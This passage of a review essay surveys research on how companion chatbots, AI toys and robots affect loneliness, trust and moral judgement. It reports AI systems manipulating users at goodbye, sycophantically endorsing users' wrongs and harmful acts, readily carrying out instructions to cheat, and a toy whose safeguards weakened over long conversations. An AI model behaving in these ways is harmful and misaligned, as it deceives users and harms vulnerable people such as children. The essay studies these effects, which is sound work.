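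Suppose, with invented numbers, that lonely people score 8 out of 10 for loneliness and use a chatbot for an hour a day, while less lonely people score 4 and use it for five minutes. If the chatbot lowers everyone's score by 1, the heavy users end at 7 and the light users at 3. Heavy use is then correlated with loneliness even though the chatbot made everyone less lonely. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes part of this problem, but it doesn't account for later events. If someone's marriage breaks down in the second week, for example, she could become both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

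Chatbot use may still cause harm. Time spent with a chatbot can replace time spent talking to friends, and someone who gets used to a companion that never disagrees may find friends more tiring. To find out whether chatbot use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot and include a group that doesn't use one. The MIT and OpenAI trial had no such group.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. This suggests that averages hide the people most at risk. A product could be harmless to nearly everyone and still seriously harm a few thousand people.

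*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. Duffy cites a later Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they used chatbots daily, though many of them may be looking for homework help rather than companionship.

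### Manipulative goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with an app for a while and then said goodbye. Two people independently sorted the replies into types, and two of the researchers then checked which ones were manipulative.

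In a study of 1,200 farewells to chatbots on six popular companion apps, roughly two in five of the replies were manipulative. Some implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies kept people talking after their goodbye for up to 14 times as long as neutral replies did. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

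Guilt trips at goodbye look like the clearest case for a fixed rule. A chatbot can follow "When the user says goodbye, say goodbye" without understanding autonomy. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, showed no manipulation, and the others could presumably have done the same. Their makers may not have planned the guilt trips, because a model trained on many romantic stories could learn to pressure users to stay without anyone intending it. But a company that measures how long people stay has little reason to remove behavior that keeps them there.

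The rule has one serious exception. Sometimes a person who says goodbye means that she is going to kill herself, and a chatbot that follows the rule and wishes her good night fails her. It needs to distinguish this goodbye from the one before bedtime, and then it should try to keep her talking. A reply that would be manipulative in another conversation could save her life, so judgement still matters even where a rule handles almost every case.

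### Talking toys

A plush bear with a recorded voice can say only what its maker recorded. Robbins recommends this kind of restriction, called envelopment, and it worked well for decades. Toy companies have begun to put general language models in these bears.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find matches and knives and discussed explicit sexual topics. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. Some toys also acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access. FoloToy withdrew the bear but soon put it back on sale, saying it had done a safety review.

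Adults who set out to find bad answers will find more of them than a four-year-old would, so these tests show that the bear could produce such answers but give little evidence of how often children hear them. The problem began with FoloToy's commercial decision to put a model meant for adults into a toy for small children. A fixed list of blocked topics would have caught much of what the testers found, but it could also block questions that should be answered, such as a child asking why the oven is hot.

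Rules meant to keep a toy safe can also make it respond badly to a child. In 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge watched a small group of young children play with a talking toy called Gabbo for the project *AI in the Early Years*. When a child told the toy that she loved it, it replied with a formal reminder to keep to its guidelines. The reply was safe in a narrow sense, but it was a poor answer to a child's affection. One bad reply probably does a child no lasting harm, but children this age are still learning how people respond to affection.

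### Children's attachment to robots

Children had bonded with robots long before language models. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (Kahn, Kanda, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012), 90 children and teenagers played with a humanoid robot for about 15 minutes. A researcher then ordered the robot into a closet while it protested that it was afraid of the dark. Most of the children believed that the robot had feelings, could be their friend and deserved fair treatment. A person controlled the robot from another room, so the children were responding to a human's skill. Today's toys can hold a conversation without an operator, and can keep doing so for months.

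The effects of these products after months of use are mostly unknown. One-way bonds could make it harder for a child to bond with people, but testing this requires studies that follow the same children for years, and talking toys with language models have not been on sale long enough.

In December 2024, the American company Embodied told customers that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Its robot Moxie, which cost about $800 and acted as a friend to children from five to ten, depended on the company's servers and would stop working without them. Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain this to their children. Some of the children were about to lose a friend for a reason unrelated to the robot's conduct, and a kinder robot would have made the loss worse. The company later released software that let owners keep their robots running, which is a better remedy for this harm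 than ethics or a safety rule.

### Robots with bodies and people who trust them

There is little evidence on harm from physical robots in homes, since few people own a humanoid. The best-known injuries come from simpler machines outside the home. At a chess tournament in Moscow in 2022, a robot arm gripped and broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger after he moved a piece too soon. A limit on the arm's force would have prevented the injury without any need for moral reasoning.

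Older experiments suggest that people trust robots too easily. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues had a robot lead people to a meeting room and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit rather than leave the way they came in, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin, Pfister and colleagues had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people on their own agreed, but 16 of 21 did when the robot posed as a food delivery robot.

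These samples are tiny, and participants in an experiment may assume that somebody is keeping them safe. Later work suggests that age matters. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read, Trippas and Belpaeme asked people to compare the lengths of lines while a group of small robots answered incorrectly aloud. Adults ignored the robots, but children aged seven to nine often repeated the robots' wrong answers.

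The robot leading people through the smoke needed to detect that it was lost and stop leading them. Better ethics would not have helped, because it had no bad intention to correct. With chatbots, misplaced trust can last for weeks instead of minutes. The Wan family alleges that their daughter followed a program's plan and hid it from her doctors, which would be an extreme example. A home robot that uses a language model could combine both problems, but nobody has yet tested enough of these robots in real homes to know how their owners would behave.

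### What lonely people gain

De Freitas, who found the manipulative goodbyes, also led some of the best research in favour of companion chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared people who talked to an AI companion with people who talked to another person or watched videos. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the human conversation did, and more than the videos. In a further week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's session. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. These findings are compatible with his other work, since an app can reduce loneliness and still manipulate users who try to leave.

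Relief after conversations over one week doesn't show that people will be less lonely over months. In a longer test, of therapy, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, studied 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half of them a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen further in the chatbot group, and the difference remained at eight weeks. Among chatbot users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average.

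Part of such an improvement can come from receiving any treatment while others wait. Therabot also differed from a commercial companion because specialists had designed it for treatment, and research staff monitored its conversations and were ready to step in. The trial is therefore better evidence for a supervised tool than for an app that a lonely person uses without supervision.

Some users credit ordinary companions with much more. Maples, Cerit, Vishwanath and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and included only students who had chosen to use the app and had not given it up. But the families' accounts of harm also rest on what people believe a chatbot did, so it would be odd to take those seriously and dismiss these 30 accounts of help.

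For robots with bodies, the best evidence concerns Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. Moyle, Jones, Murfield and colleagues (2017) tested it on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes over ten weeks. Some residents had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and others had their usual care. Compared with usual care, Paro slightly increased pleasure and slightly reduced agitation, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping residents engaged. Much of the comfort may have come from holding something soft. Paro provides this comfort without ethical reasoning, and it has very little opportunity to do harm because it cannot speak, flatter anyone or give medical advice.

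## Whether machines without ethics change people's own moral judgement

Unlike Paro, the robotic seal, a machine that talks can change what its user thinks is right, even if she is never harmed. It might treat a request to do something wrong as a practical question, agree with her whatever she has done, or cheat for her. People might also copy the machine's behaviour, or lose the habit of making moral decisions because it makes them instead. Most experiments on these possible effects last a single session, whereas people form their morals over years.

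### A question that sounds like consent

Suppose the woman who wants a fourth glass of wine asks her robot for it, and the robot replies, "Red or white?" People usually ask that only when they are willing to serve the wine, so even before the robot pours anything, she may conclude that it sees nothing wrong with another glass.

Robots can give this impression because they typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguous command, before any program checks whether the act is permissible, as Jackson and Williams (2019) explain in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. A robot that would never hit anyone might still respond to an order to punch Sean by asking which Sean.

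The researchers tested the effect on 58 Americans recruited online. Everyone watched a video of two computers in a laboratory, one of which was running an experiment, and rated how permissible it would be for a humanoid robot called Pepper to knock over one of the computers. Half of the participants then saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange, but about inspecting a computer. Everyone then repeated the ratings.

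At first, participants thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, rating it about 2 on average on a scale where 7 meant completely permissible. Those who heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over then moved towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation more than the others, which is a large effect. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and anything from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations is plausible.

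The robot may not have caused this effect, because only one group heard a person ask for the damage. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this request could have changed people's ratings by itself. A viewer who sees a laboratory worker calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over might reasonably assume that it is broken. The participants also rated only what it was permissible for the robot to do, so the experiment did not test whether they became more willing to damage anything themselves.

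A later experiment kept the request the same and varied the robot's reply. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people a video of an office worker who is alone in the building, decides to take a bonus and asks the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asked whether the worker meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it replied that it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The data were about 19 times as likely if the refusal had this effect as if it made no difference.

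Both groups heard the same request, so the robot's reply must explain the difference. But the experiment had no version in which the robot stayed silent, and nobody rated the theft beforehand. Jackson and Williams therefore accept that they cannot tell whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. The video also stopped before the robot that asked the question would have refused.

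Their solution needs very little ethical reasoning. The program simulates carrying out each possible meaning of a command. If several meanings are permissible, the robot asks the user to choose among only those. If none are, it explains why it can't comply. In the cash box case, it only had to find "steal" on a list of forbidden actions, so defenders of safe design could fairly claim this as a success for their approach. But the robot has to check the list before it speaks as well as before it moves. A list would be less help with the wine, because pouring wine is not a forbidden action.

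### An adviser who always takes the user's side

Sycophantic chatbots can do obvious harm to delusional users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler effects on ordinary people who have quarrelled with someone.

Researchers measured how often 11 language models approve of what a user has done. In one test, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

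In the most realistic of three experiments on people, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship, a reduction of roughly 10%.

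In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined that they were in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and people who received approval were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

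Some obvious remedies didn't work. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that the reply came from an AI, participants trusted it less than a reply supposedly from a human, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. Making the reply sound cold and mechanical made no difference to that judgement either. The effect came from what the machine wrote, so it would probably also occur with a robot that didn't look human, although people who worry about androids often blame their human appearance.

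The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants still rated these replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice. They often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", which suggests they didn't realise it was taking their side.

These experiments compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones and had no neutral chatbot. The disapproving chatbot may have made people more apologetic than they would have been alone, so part of the difference could come from its effect rather than from harm done by the approving one. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether they later acted on them.

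Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of morality, because the chatbot heard only one side of the real conflicts and some participants may have been right. A woman who apologises to a bullying brother because a chatbot disapproved of her has not become a better person. The Reddit cases partly avoid this problem because thousands of strangers could read them, though they reflect the moral views of Reddit users.

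### Cheating through a machine

A man who would never lie to his insurer might still tell a robot filing his claim for a broken window to "get as much as you can." If the robot exaggerates the damage, he can tell himself that he never asked it to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can delegate to a machine without spelling out the lie.

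They used a simple game. A participant rolls a die in private ten times and reports each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six. Nobody can catch an individual liar. In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or gave the job to a machine, with instructions in one of three forms. Some wrote a rule for what to report after each number. Others trained the machine by choosing among honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest examples. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate at all, and gave nearly the same results:

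| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

More people requested cheating when they could describe it less precisely. Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" knows that she is lying. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the machine, and those who set it halfway may not have thought they were asking for lies.

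Someone who reported ten sixes would earn only 60 cents, 25 more than an honest player could expect. Other researchers have found that cheating in this game predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so it is a better test than such small stakes suggest. But the studies measured only what people did, and those who turned the dial may have believed as firmly as before that cheating is wrong. If so, the machine helped them act against their moral judgement without changing it.

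In later studies, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die game, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked human assistants. When the task was to report income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human assistants.

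When told to cheat fully, human assistants complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although they lost money by refusing. Language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die game. Other people will often refuse to help a dishonest person, and machines remove much of this obstacle.

This is some of the best evidence for giving machines the ability to refuse for moral reasons. It also gives some support to fixed rules, because the most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. But each task needs its own ban, and a household robot will do tasks that nobody wrote a ban for. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often.

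### Following a robot's example

Children learn a good deal about right and wrong by copying the people around them. If they also copy robots, a robot that lies or ignores people could teach them to do the same.

In the best-known experiment on this, a line-judging test, Vollmer and colleagues found that children often repeated robots' wrong answers but adults ignored them. The experiment adapts a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. Of the 60 adults, a third judged the lines alone, a third after hearing three people who had been told what to answer, and a third after hearing three robots. Wrong answers from people did make the adults less accurate, so they were not immune to pressure in general.

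The 43 children did the test either alone or with the robots. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. When the robots were right, children with the robots did about as well as children alone, so the robots were not merely distracting them.

Vollmer and colleagues did not test how children respond to other children, so their experiment cannot show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into the school.

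Later research has complicated the finding about adults. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) describes the results as inconsistent and suggests that they depend on the task, with people more likely to conform when the right answer is unclear. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people follow robots less than humans in simple visual tasks, but robots have more influence when people are uncertain, such as when judging someone's emotions. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* separates two reasons for conforming. People go along with a group to be accepted mainly when the group is human, but they treat a computer, a robot and a person about equally as sources of information.

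This matters for morals because moral questions are often less clear than the length of a line. An adult who ignores a robot's opinion about a line may still listen when it tells her whether her mother belongs in a care home. *Moral conformity in a digital world* examines this question by replacing the lines in Asch's conformity experiments with judgements of moral character, and some of the human groups with artificial agents.

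Children's own accounts are poor evidence of how much they copy robots. In a school study called *Who will you imitate?*, children played an imitation game with a robot that sometimes made odd movements. Most said they had copied it, but video recordings showed that they copied the odd movements less than they had claimed. They may have given the answer they thought the adults wanted. If children exaggerate in this way, a survey asking them whether a robot has changed their behaviour could find an influence that isn't there.

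### Losing the practice

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn to judge moral situations through repeated practice, and that they may lose this ability, or never gain it, if machines take away their chances to practise. She compares moral skills with the skills of a craft. A weaver who spends her life minding a mechanical loom never learns to weave well by hand. Like Sullins, Vallor draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom.

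Care is one of her main examples. A man who looks after his father has to work out when to insist on a bath and when to let it go. He will sometimes get this wrong and see the result in his father's face. If a robot gives the baths, his father may be cleaner and less embarrassed, but the son gets less practice in the patience and tact he may need later with his wife or children.

The comparison with weaving makes deskilling plausible but doesn't establish it. People practise moral skills in nearly everything they do with others, so the son could lose this occasion for practice and still have many more. An exhausted carer may also learn resentment instead of patience, and a robot that lets him sleep might make him kinder. Vallor allows that technology could improve moral skills, as the word "upskilling" in her title indicates.

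Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019) distinguishes moral agents, who act and take responsibility, from moral patients, whom others can treat well or badly. A normal adult is both. Danaher argues that as robots do more for people, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and will increasingly just receive what machines provide. He thinks this threatens liberal democracy, which assumes that citizens can run their own lives.

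Vallor argues that people lose their skill at moral judgement, while Danaher argues that they might keep it but stop using it. For example, a retired judge whose robot settles the neighbours' disputes could still settle them well herself, but nobody asks her any more and eventually she doesn't mind. This can happen even if the robot never makes a bad decision.

Danaher's argument depends on what people do with the freedom that machines give them, such as watching television or joining the parish council. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, only about half of the people given a choice let a machine report their die rolls, and 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time. This is some evidence against the idea that people give up decisions whenever they can, but it may not apply to work like caring for a parent, which can take years, because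 reporting a die roll takes only a few seconds.

No study described here has measured either deskilling or passivity. Köbis and colleagues measured people's honesty while they were delegating, but did not follow them afterwards to see whether they became less honest without the machine. Cheng and colleagues found that approving chatbots rarely mention the other person's point of view, but did not test whether users lose the ability to imagine it. There is also no standard test of moral skill. Kilov's team asked language models and ordinary people to find the morally important details in a story full of irrelevant ones, and that task could be used as a test. Researchers could give it to the same people before they get a robot and again some years later.

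### Robots that object

If a robot's question can make a theft seem more acceptable, its refusal might make theft seem less acceptable. The cash box experiment is consistent with this. Jackson and Williams also suggest that a tactful reply to an immoral command could strengthen the norm that the command violates. For example, a robot might ask "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" or explain why it won't do it.

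In *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?* (2021), Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that social robots can help people become more virtuous. This reverses Vallor's reasoning, since if people acquire virtues through practice, a machine that gets them to practise more could improve them. For instance, a robot could remind a man who wants to control his temper to wait before he answers an angry letter, or ask a child how her brother felt when she took his toy. The robot would not need virtues of its own to do this.

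This is a good argument for a robot that helps someone keep a resolution she has already made, but it is weaker when the robot has to decide what virtue requires. A robot that tells an angry man to calm down may be wrong if his landlord really has cheated him, and his anger might get him his deposit back. Companies would also need a reason to build a robot that often objects. People preferred the chatbot that told them they were right, so a company selling such a robot may lose customers to one selling a robot that flatters them.

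A robot's objections can also backfire. Jackson and Williams note that earlier research found people liked a robot less when its refusal of a command was too harsh or too mild for the offence. If a robot scolds its owner for eating a third biscuit, she may start to ignore it, even when it warns her about the gas.

The lack of long studies weakens both sides of this dispute. Participants who rated theft as less acceptable a minute after a robot refused to steal may have returned to their old view within hours, and so may those who rated damage to a computer as more acceptable. People's morals have to withstand bad films and dishonest colleagues, so a single remark from a robot probably has little lasting effect. Repetition could matter more: a chatbot that takes someone's side in every quarrel for five years may have an effect that no eight-round conversation can reveal, or the person may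 get used to it and stop paying attention.

### When the machine reasons well

Deskilling remains a problem for people who want robots to reason about ethics, because robots that do this well could make it worse. A person who has had ten years of excellent advice from a robot may be unable to tell when its advice is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found in one experiment that an adviser's approval affected people more if they considered the adviser objective. People would probably consider a robot with a good record more objective than most of their relatives.

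Safe design has the same problem, since a robot that stops serving wine after three glasses also takes a decision away from its owner. A robot that obeys every order leaves that decision to the owner, but the experiments on cheating suggest that an obedient machine makes it easier for people to do things a human assistant would have refused to do.

Those who think no machine can be moral have the clearest remedy, which is to leave moral decisions to people. This protects the practice in making moral decisions that Vallor values. But it is hard to enforce in private homes, where anyone can ask a chatbot whether to forgive her husband. It also has a drawback for the people affected by the decisions, since a patient might be better off with a good machine than with a carer who is still learning.

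The way a machine hands decisions back to its user may matter more than how well it reasons. In the die experiments, people who had to write out each rule were five times as likely to be honest as those who set a dial. A home robot could likewise make its owner state what she wants it to tell the insurer. If she described a quarrel with her sister, it could ask what her sister would say before offering an opinion. This would leave some of the thinking to her, but it would also be slower and more annoying, and someone who bought a robot to save trouble might switch the feature off.

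### From a laboratory to a culture

A culture's morals include what people expect of one another and what they will criticise, so a change in one person's ratings is not yet a change in the culture. Suppose owners of companion robots became less willing to apologise. The culture would have changed only if people without robots also began to expect fewer apologies, or stopped minding when they didn't get one.

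Researchers could detect a slow change of this kind in a population by repeating the same test for decades, as they have with Asch's line-judging test since the 1950s. Vollmer and colleagues cite a review of 133 repetitions of that test, which found that adults have become less likely to conform. The repetitions cannot explain why, because many other things changed over those decades.

To find the cause, researchers would need to compare places that got the machines at different times. A health service could supply companion robots to some districts, chosen by lottery, three years before the others. Researchers would measure people's honesty and willingness to repair quarrels beforehand and every year afterwards, including among neighbours who have no robot. If these declined first in the early districts and later in the rest, the robots would be a likely cause. If only the owners changed,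 the effect would be real but smaller than Vallor and Danaher fear.

Researchers would have to measure what people do as well as what they say, since the children in the imitation game claimed to have copied more than they did. They might use insurers' records of false claims or count the visits that care home residents receive. They should also test people with the machine switched off, because someone who behaves well only when a robot prompts her has not kept the skill of moral judgement herself.

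Chatbots may have spread too widely for researchers to compare users cleanly with non-users. Nearly a third of American teenagers use one for serious conversations instead of talking to a person, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. Teenagers who don't probably differ from those who do in other ways, and the two groups go to school together. Humanoid robots are still rare in homes, so researchers can take baseline measurements before most families have one.

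## Human-like machines as servants, carers and partners

People can also form habits through how they treat a machine, whatever it says to them. James Gaskin, an information systems researcher at Brigham Young University, had a five-year-old daughter who would question Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for hours and keep demanding jokes. When he asked her to say "please", the word confused the device, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). He began to wonder whether people who drop their manners with a machine also drop them with each other.

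A human-shaped robot raises this question in more settings. It may take orders all day in front of children, wash an old man in place of a nurse, or share someone's bed. Harm can come from how people treat the machine, or from the loss of the person it replaces, even if the machine never does anything wrong.

### The cruel habits argument

Immanuel Kant thought that animals have no moral status because they are not rational, so nobody can wrong a dog. He still condemned cruelty to dogs, because he thought a person who ignores an animal's suffering is more likely to treat people badly. Philosophers call the duty not to be cruel to a dog an indirect duty, because it concerns the dog but is owed to other people. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, applies the same reasoning to social robots and has discussed giving them some legal protection. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships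 with robots*, calls this the "cruel habits" argument.

Robots arouse some of the same feelings that animals do. In 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot to show that it can keep its balance. Sparrow reports that the video had about 20 million views and many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel.

The usual reply is that users know the difference between a machine and a person. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, found little evidence that people who abuse AI assistants go on to treat people the same way. They describe a study in which users insulted an early chatbot called Jabberwacky and made sexual remarks to it far more often and more aggressively than people do with each other. The study's researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. Adults also tend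 to speak more loudly and slowly to devices than to people, according to *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*.

In the best-known version of his obedience experiments, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, and about two thirds went up to the maximum. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* recounts that when other researchers repeated the experiment with a robot as the victim, every participant went up to the maximum. The participants probably didn't mistake the robot for a man.

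But people can form a habit even when they know the difference between a machine and a person. A boxer knows that a punchbag isn't a person, but hitting it still makes him better at hitting people. Lima and Morisseau also point out that people now talk to each other through much the same chat windows they use for automated services, which may make it easier to carry a tone from one to the other.

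### Experiments on spillover to people

Burton and Gaskin, in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to compare their politeness towards digital assistants with their politeness in general. They expected people who were curt with the machines to be curt with people too, but found no such effect, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). The participants were young adults, whose manners are mostly settled. Burton and Gaskin think children or a robot with expressive eyes would give a different result, but they tested neither.

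In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested 22 children aged five to ten. A character on a tablet, which a researcher secretly operated, taught each child to say the nonsense word "bungo" whenever the character spoke too slowly. Later, the child's parent and an unfamiliar researcher each slowed their speech without mentioning the word. Of the children, 68% said "bungo" to their parent and 55% used it again at home, but only 18% said it to the unfamiliar researcher.

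The children learned a way of speaking from a machine within minutes and then chose whom to use it on. Most used it with their parents, as an affectionate joke. This is reassuring about how children treat strangers, but less so about how they behave at home, because a child who gets used to barking orders might be polite to her teacher and still bark at her mother. Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that talking to such a device might still subtly influence children's tone with other people.

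The largest experiments give more reason for concern. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 American adults play a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Refusing earns a player more in that round, but both do badly if both refuse. Participants first played ten rounds against a program that some believed was a person and the others knew was a bot. They then played ten rounds with a new, human partner.

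Those who had knowingly played a bot cooperated less with the person afterwards. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. If people would otherwise have cooperated half the time, the rate would fall to about 32% in the first and 43% in the second. The second experiment is more reliable, because in the first, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real. Participants felt less empathy for a bot before the game began, and this explained part of the later drop.

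Some of the programs copied the participant's choice from the previous round, so they repaid cooperation and punished selfishness. People who had played one of these cooperated more with their next partner than people whose program had chosen at random. Programs that always cooperated had a smaller benefit, and participants took advantage of them more when they knew they were playing a bot. In the second experiment, both benefits faded within a few rounds.

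The bots were simple programs without faces, and nobody abused them. Harrell and Traeger also had no group that skipped the first game, so people may have become more cooperative after playing with a supposed person, rather than less cooperative after playing with a bot. Still, the results suggest that a servant that tolerates any treatment may be a worse influence than one that responds to how people treat it.

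Rudeness to a robot can also affect people who overhear it. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because of the effect on the speaker and on others. A boy who hears his father swear at the kitchen robot may learn that men talk this way when they are annoyed.

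A robot that could reason about ethics might reduce this harm. It could stop working for someone who screams at it every morning, but excuse a scream from someone who has just hit his thumb with a hammer. Much simpler designs could provide some of the same benefit. The copying program only repeated the last move, and Google and Amazon already offer features that thank or compliment children for asking politely.

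### Sparrow's asymmetry

Sparrow thinks cruelty to a robot can be wrong even if it never affects how anyone treats people. He notes that scholars have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour, and he doubts that anyone will be newly persuaded by the argument that cruelty to robots forms cruel habits. He relies instead on virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it reveals.

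Sparrow imagines a man who owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man is considerate to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Neither robot feels anything, yet Sparrow expects many people to call this racist and wrong. Cappuccio et al. similarly argue that people who mistreat social robots damage their own characters.

Sparrow argues that kindness to a robot does not show virtue, even though cruelty to one can show vice. He thinks someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats is doing nothing admirable. He accepts that this might teach her to be kind to real dogs, but denies that it is itself kindness.

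He argues partly by comparison with failed attempts. People judge a bungled murder attempt to be nearly as bad as murder, but give much less credit for a hopeless attempt to help someone. Any attempt to hurt or please a robot is also hopeless, so the cruelty is still nearly as bad as if it had succeeded, while the kindness deserves much less credit.

Sparrow also relies on Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom. A kind person has to understand the world well enough to direct her kindness at those who can benefit from it, whereas cruelty doesn't require this understanding. Sparrow makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot dog for a real one. He also allows that a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing real concern for dogs.

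Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes the asymmetry. According to Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, he argues that vice needs practical wisdom too, since someone who wants to harm a robot has to know its weak points. But Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which a torturer can have, so this argument seems weak.

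Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people judge as Sparrow does. They asked 146 American adults to read short descriptions of terrible to admirable conduct towards robots, and to rate both the act and the person's virtue. They found no asymmetry between bad and good conduct. In a simple average of their published scores, the worst acts rate about 3.1 out of 10 for virtue and the best about 7.9, equally far from the middle of the scale.

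This is a fairly weak test, because answers to the three questions about whether an act was permissible were barely consistent with one another (the scale's reliability was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). In addition, Sparrow is mainly defending a view about how people should judge, which a survey cannot refute. If he is right, giving the black butler the ability to reason about ethics would not make beating it any less wrong, because the fault is in the man who beats it.

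### Robots in place of carers

A cleaner who mops an old woman's kitchen may also stay for a ten-minute chat. If a robot does the mopping instead, she loses the chat, even though nobody meant to replace it. Noel and Amanda Sharkey warned in *Granny and the robots* (2012) that care robots could leave old people with less human contact. Nyholm et al. explain in *Social Robots and Society* (2023) that such contact reduces stress and helps to prevent cognitive decline.

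The Sharkeys also feared that robots would take away old people's dignity and deceive them. A woman lifted out of bed by a machine may feel treated like an object, and a man with dementia may believe that his robot pet is alive. In an earlier paper on robot nannies, they warned that children who spent long hours in a robot's care might not form healthy attachments.

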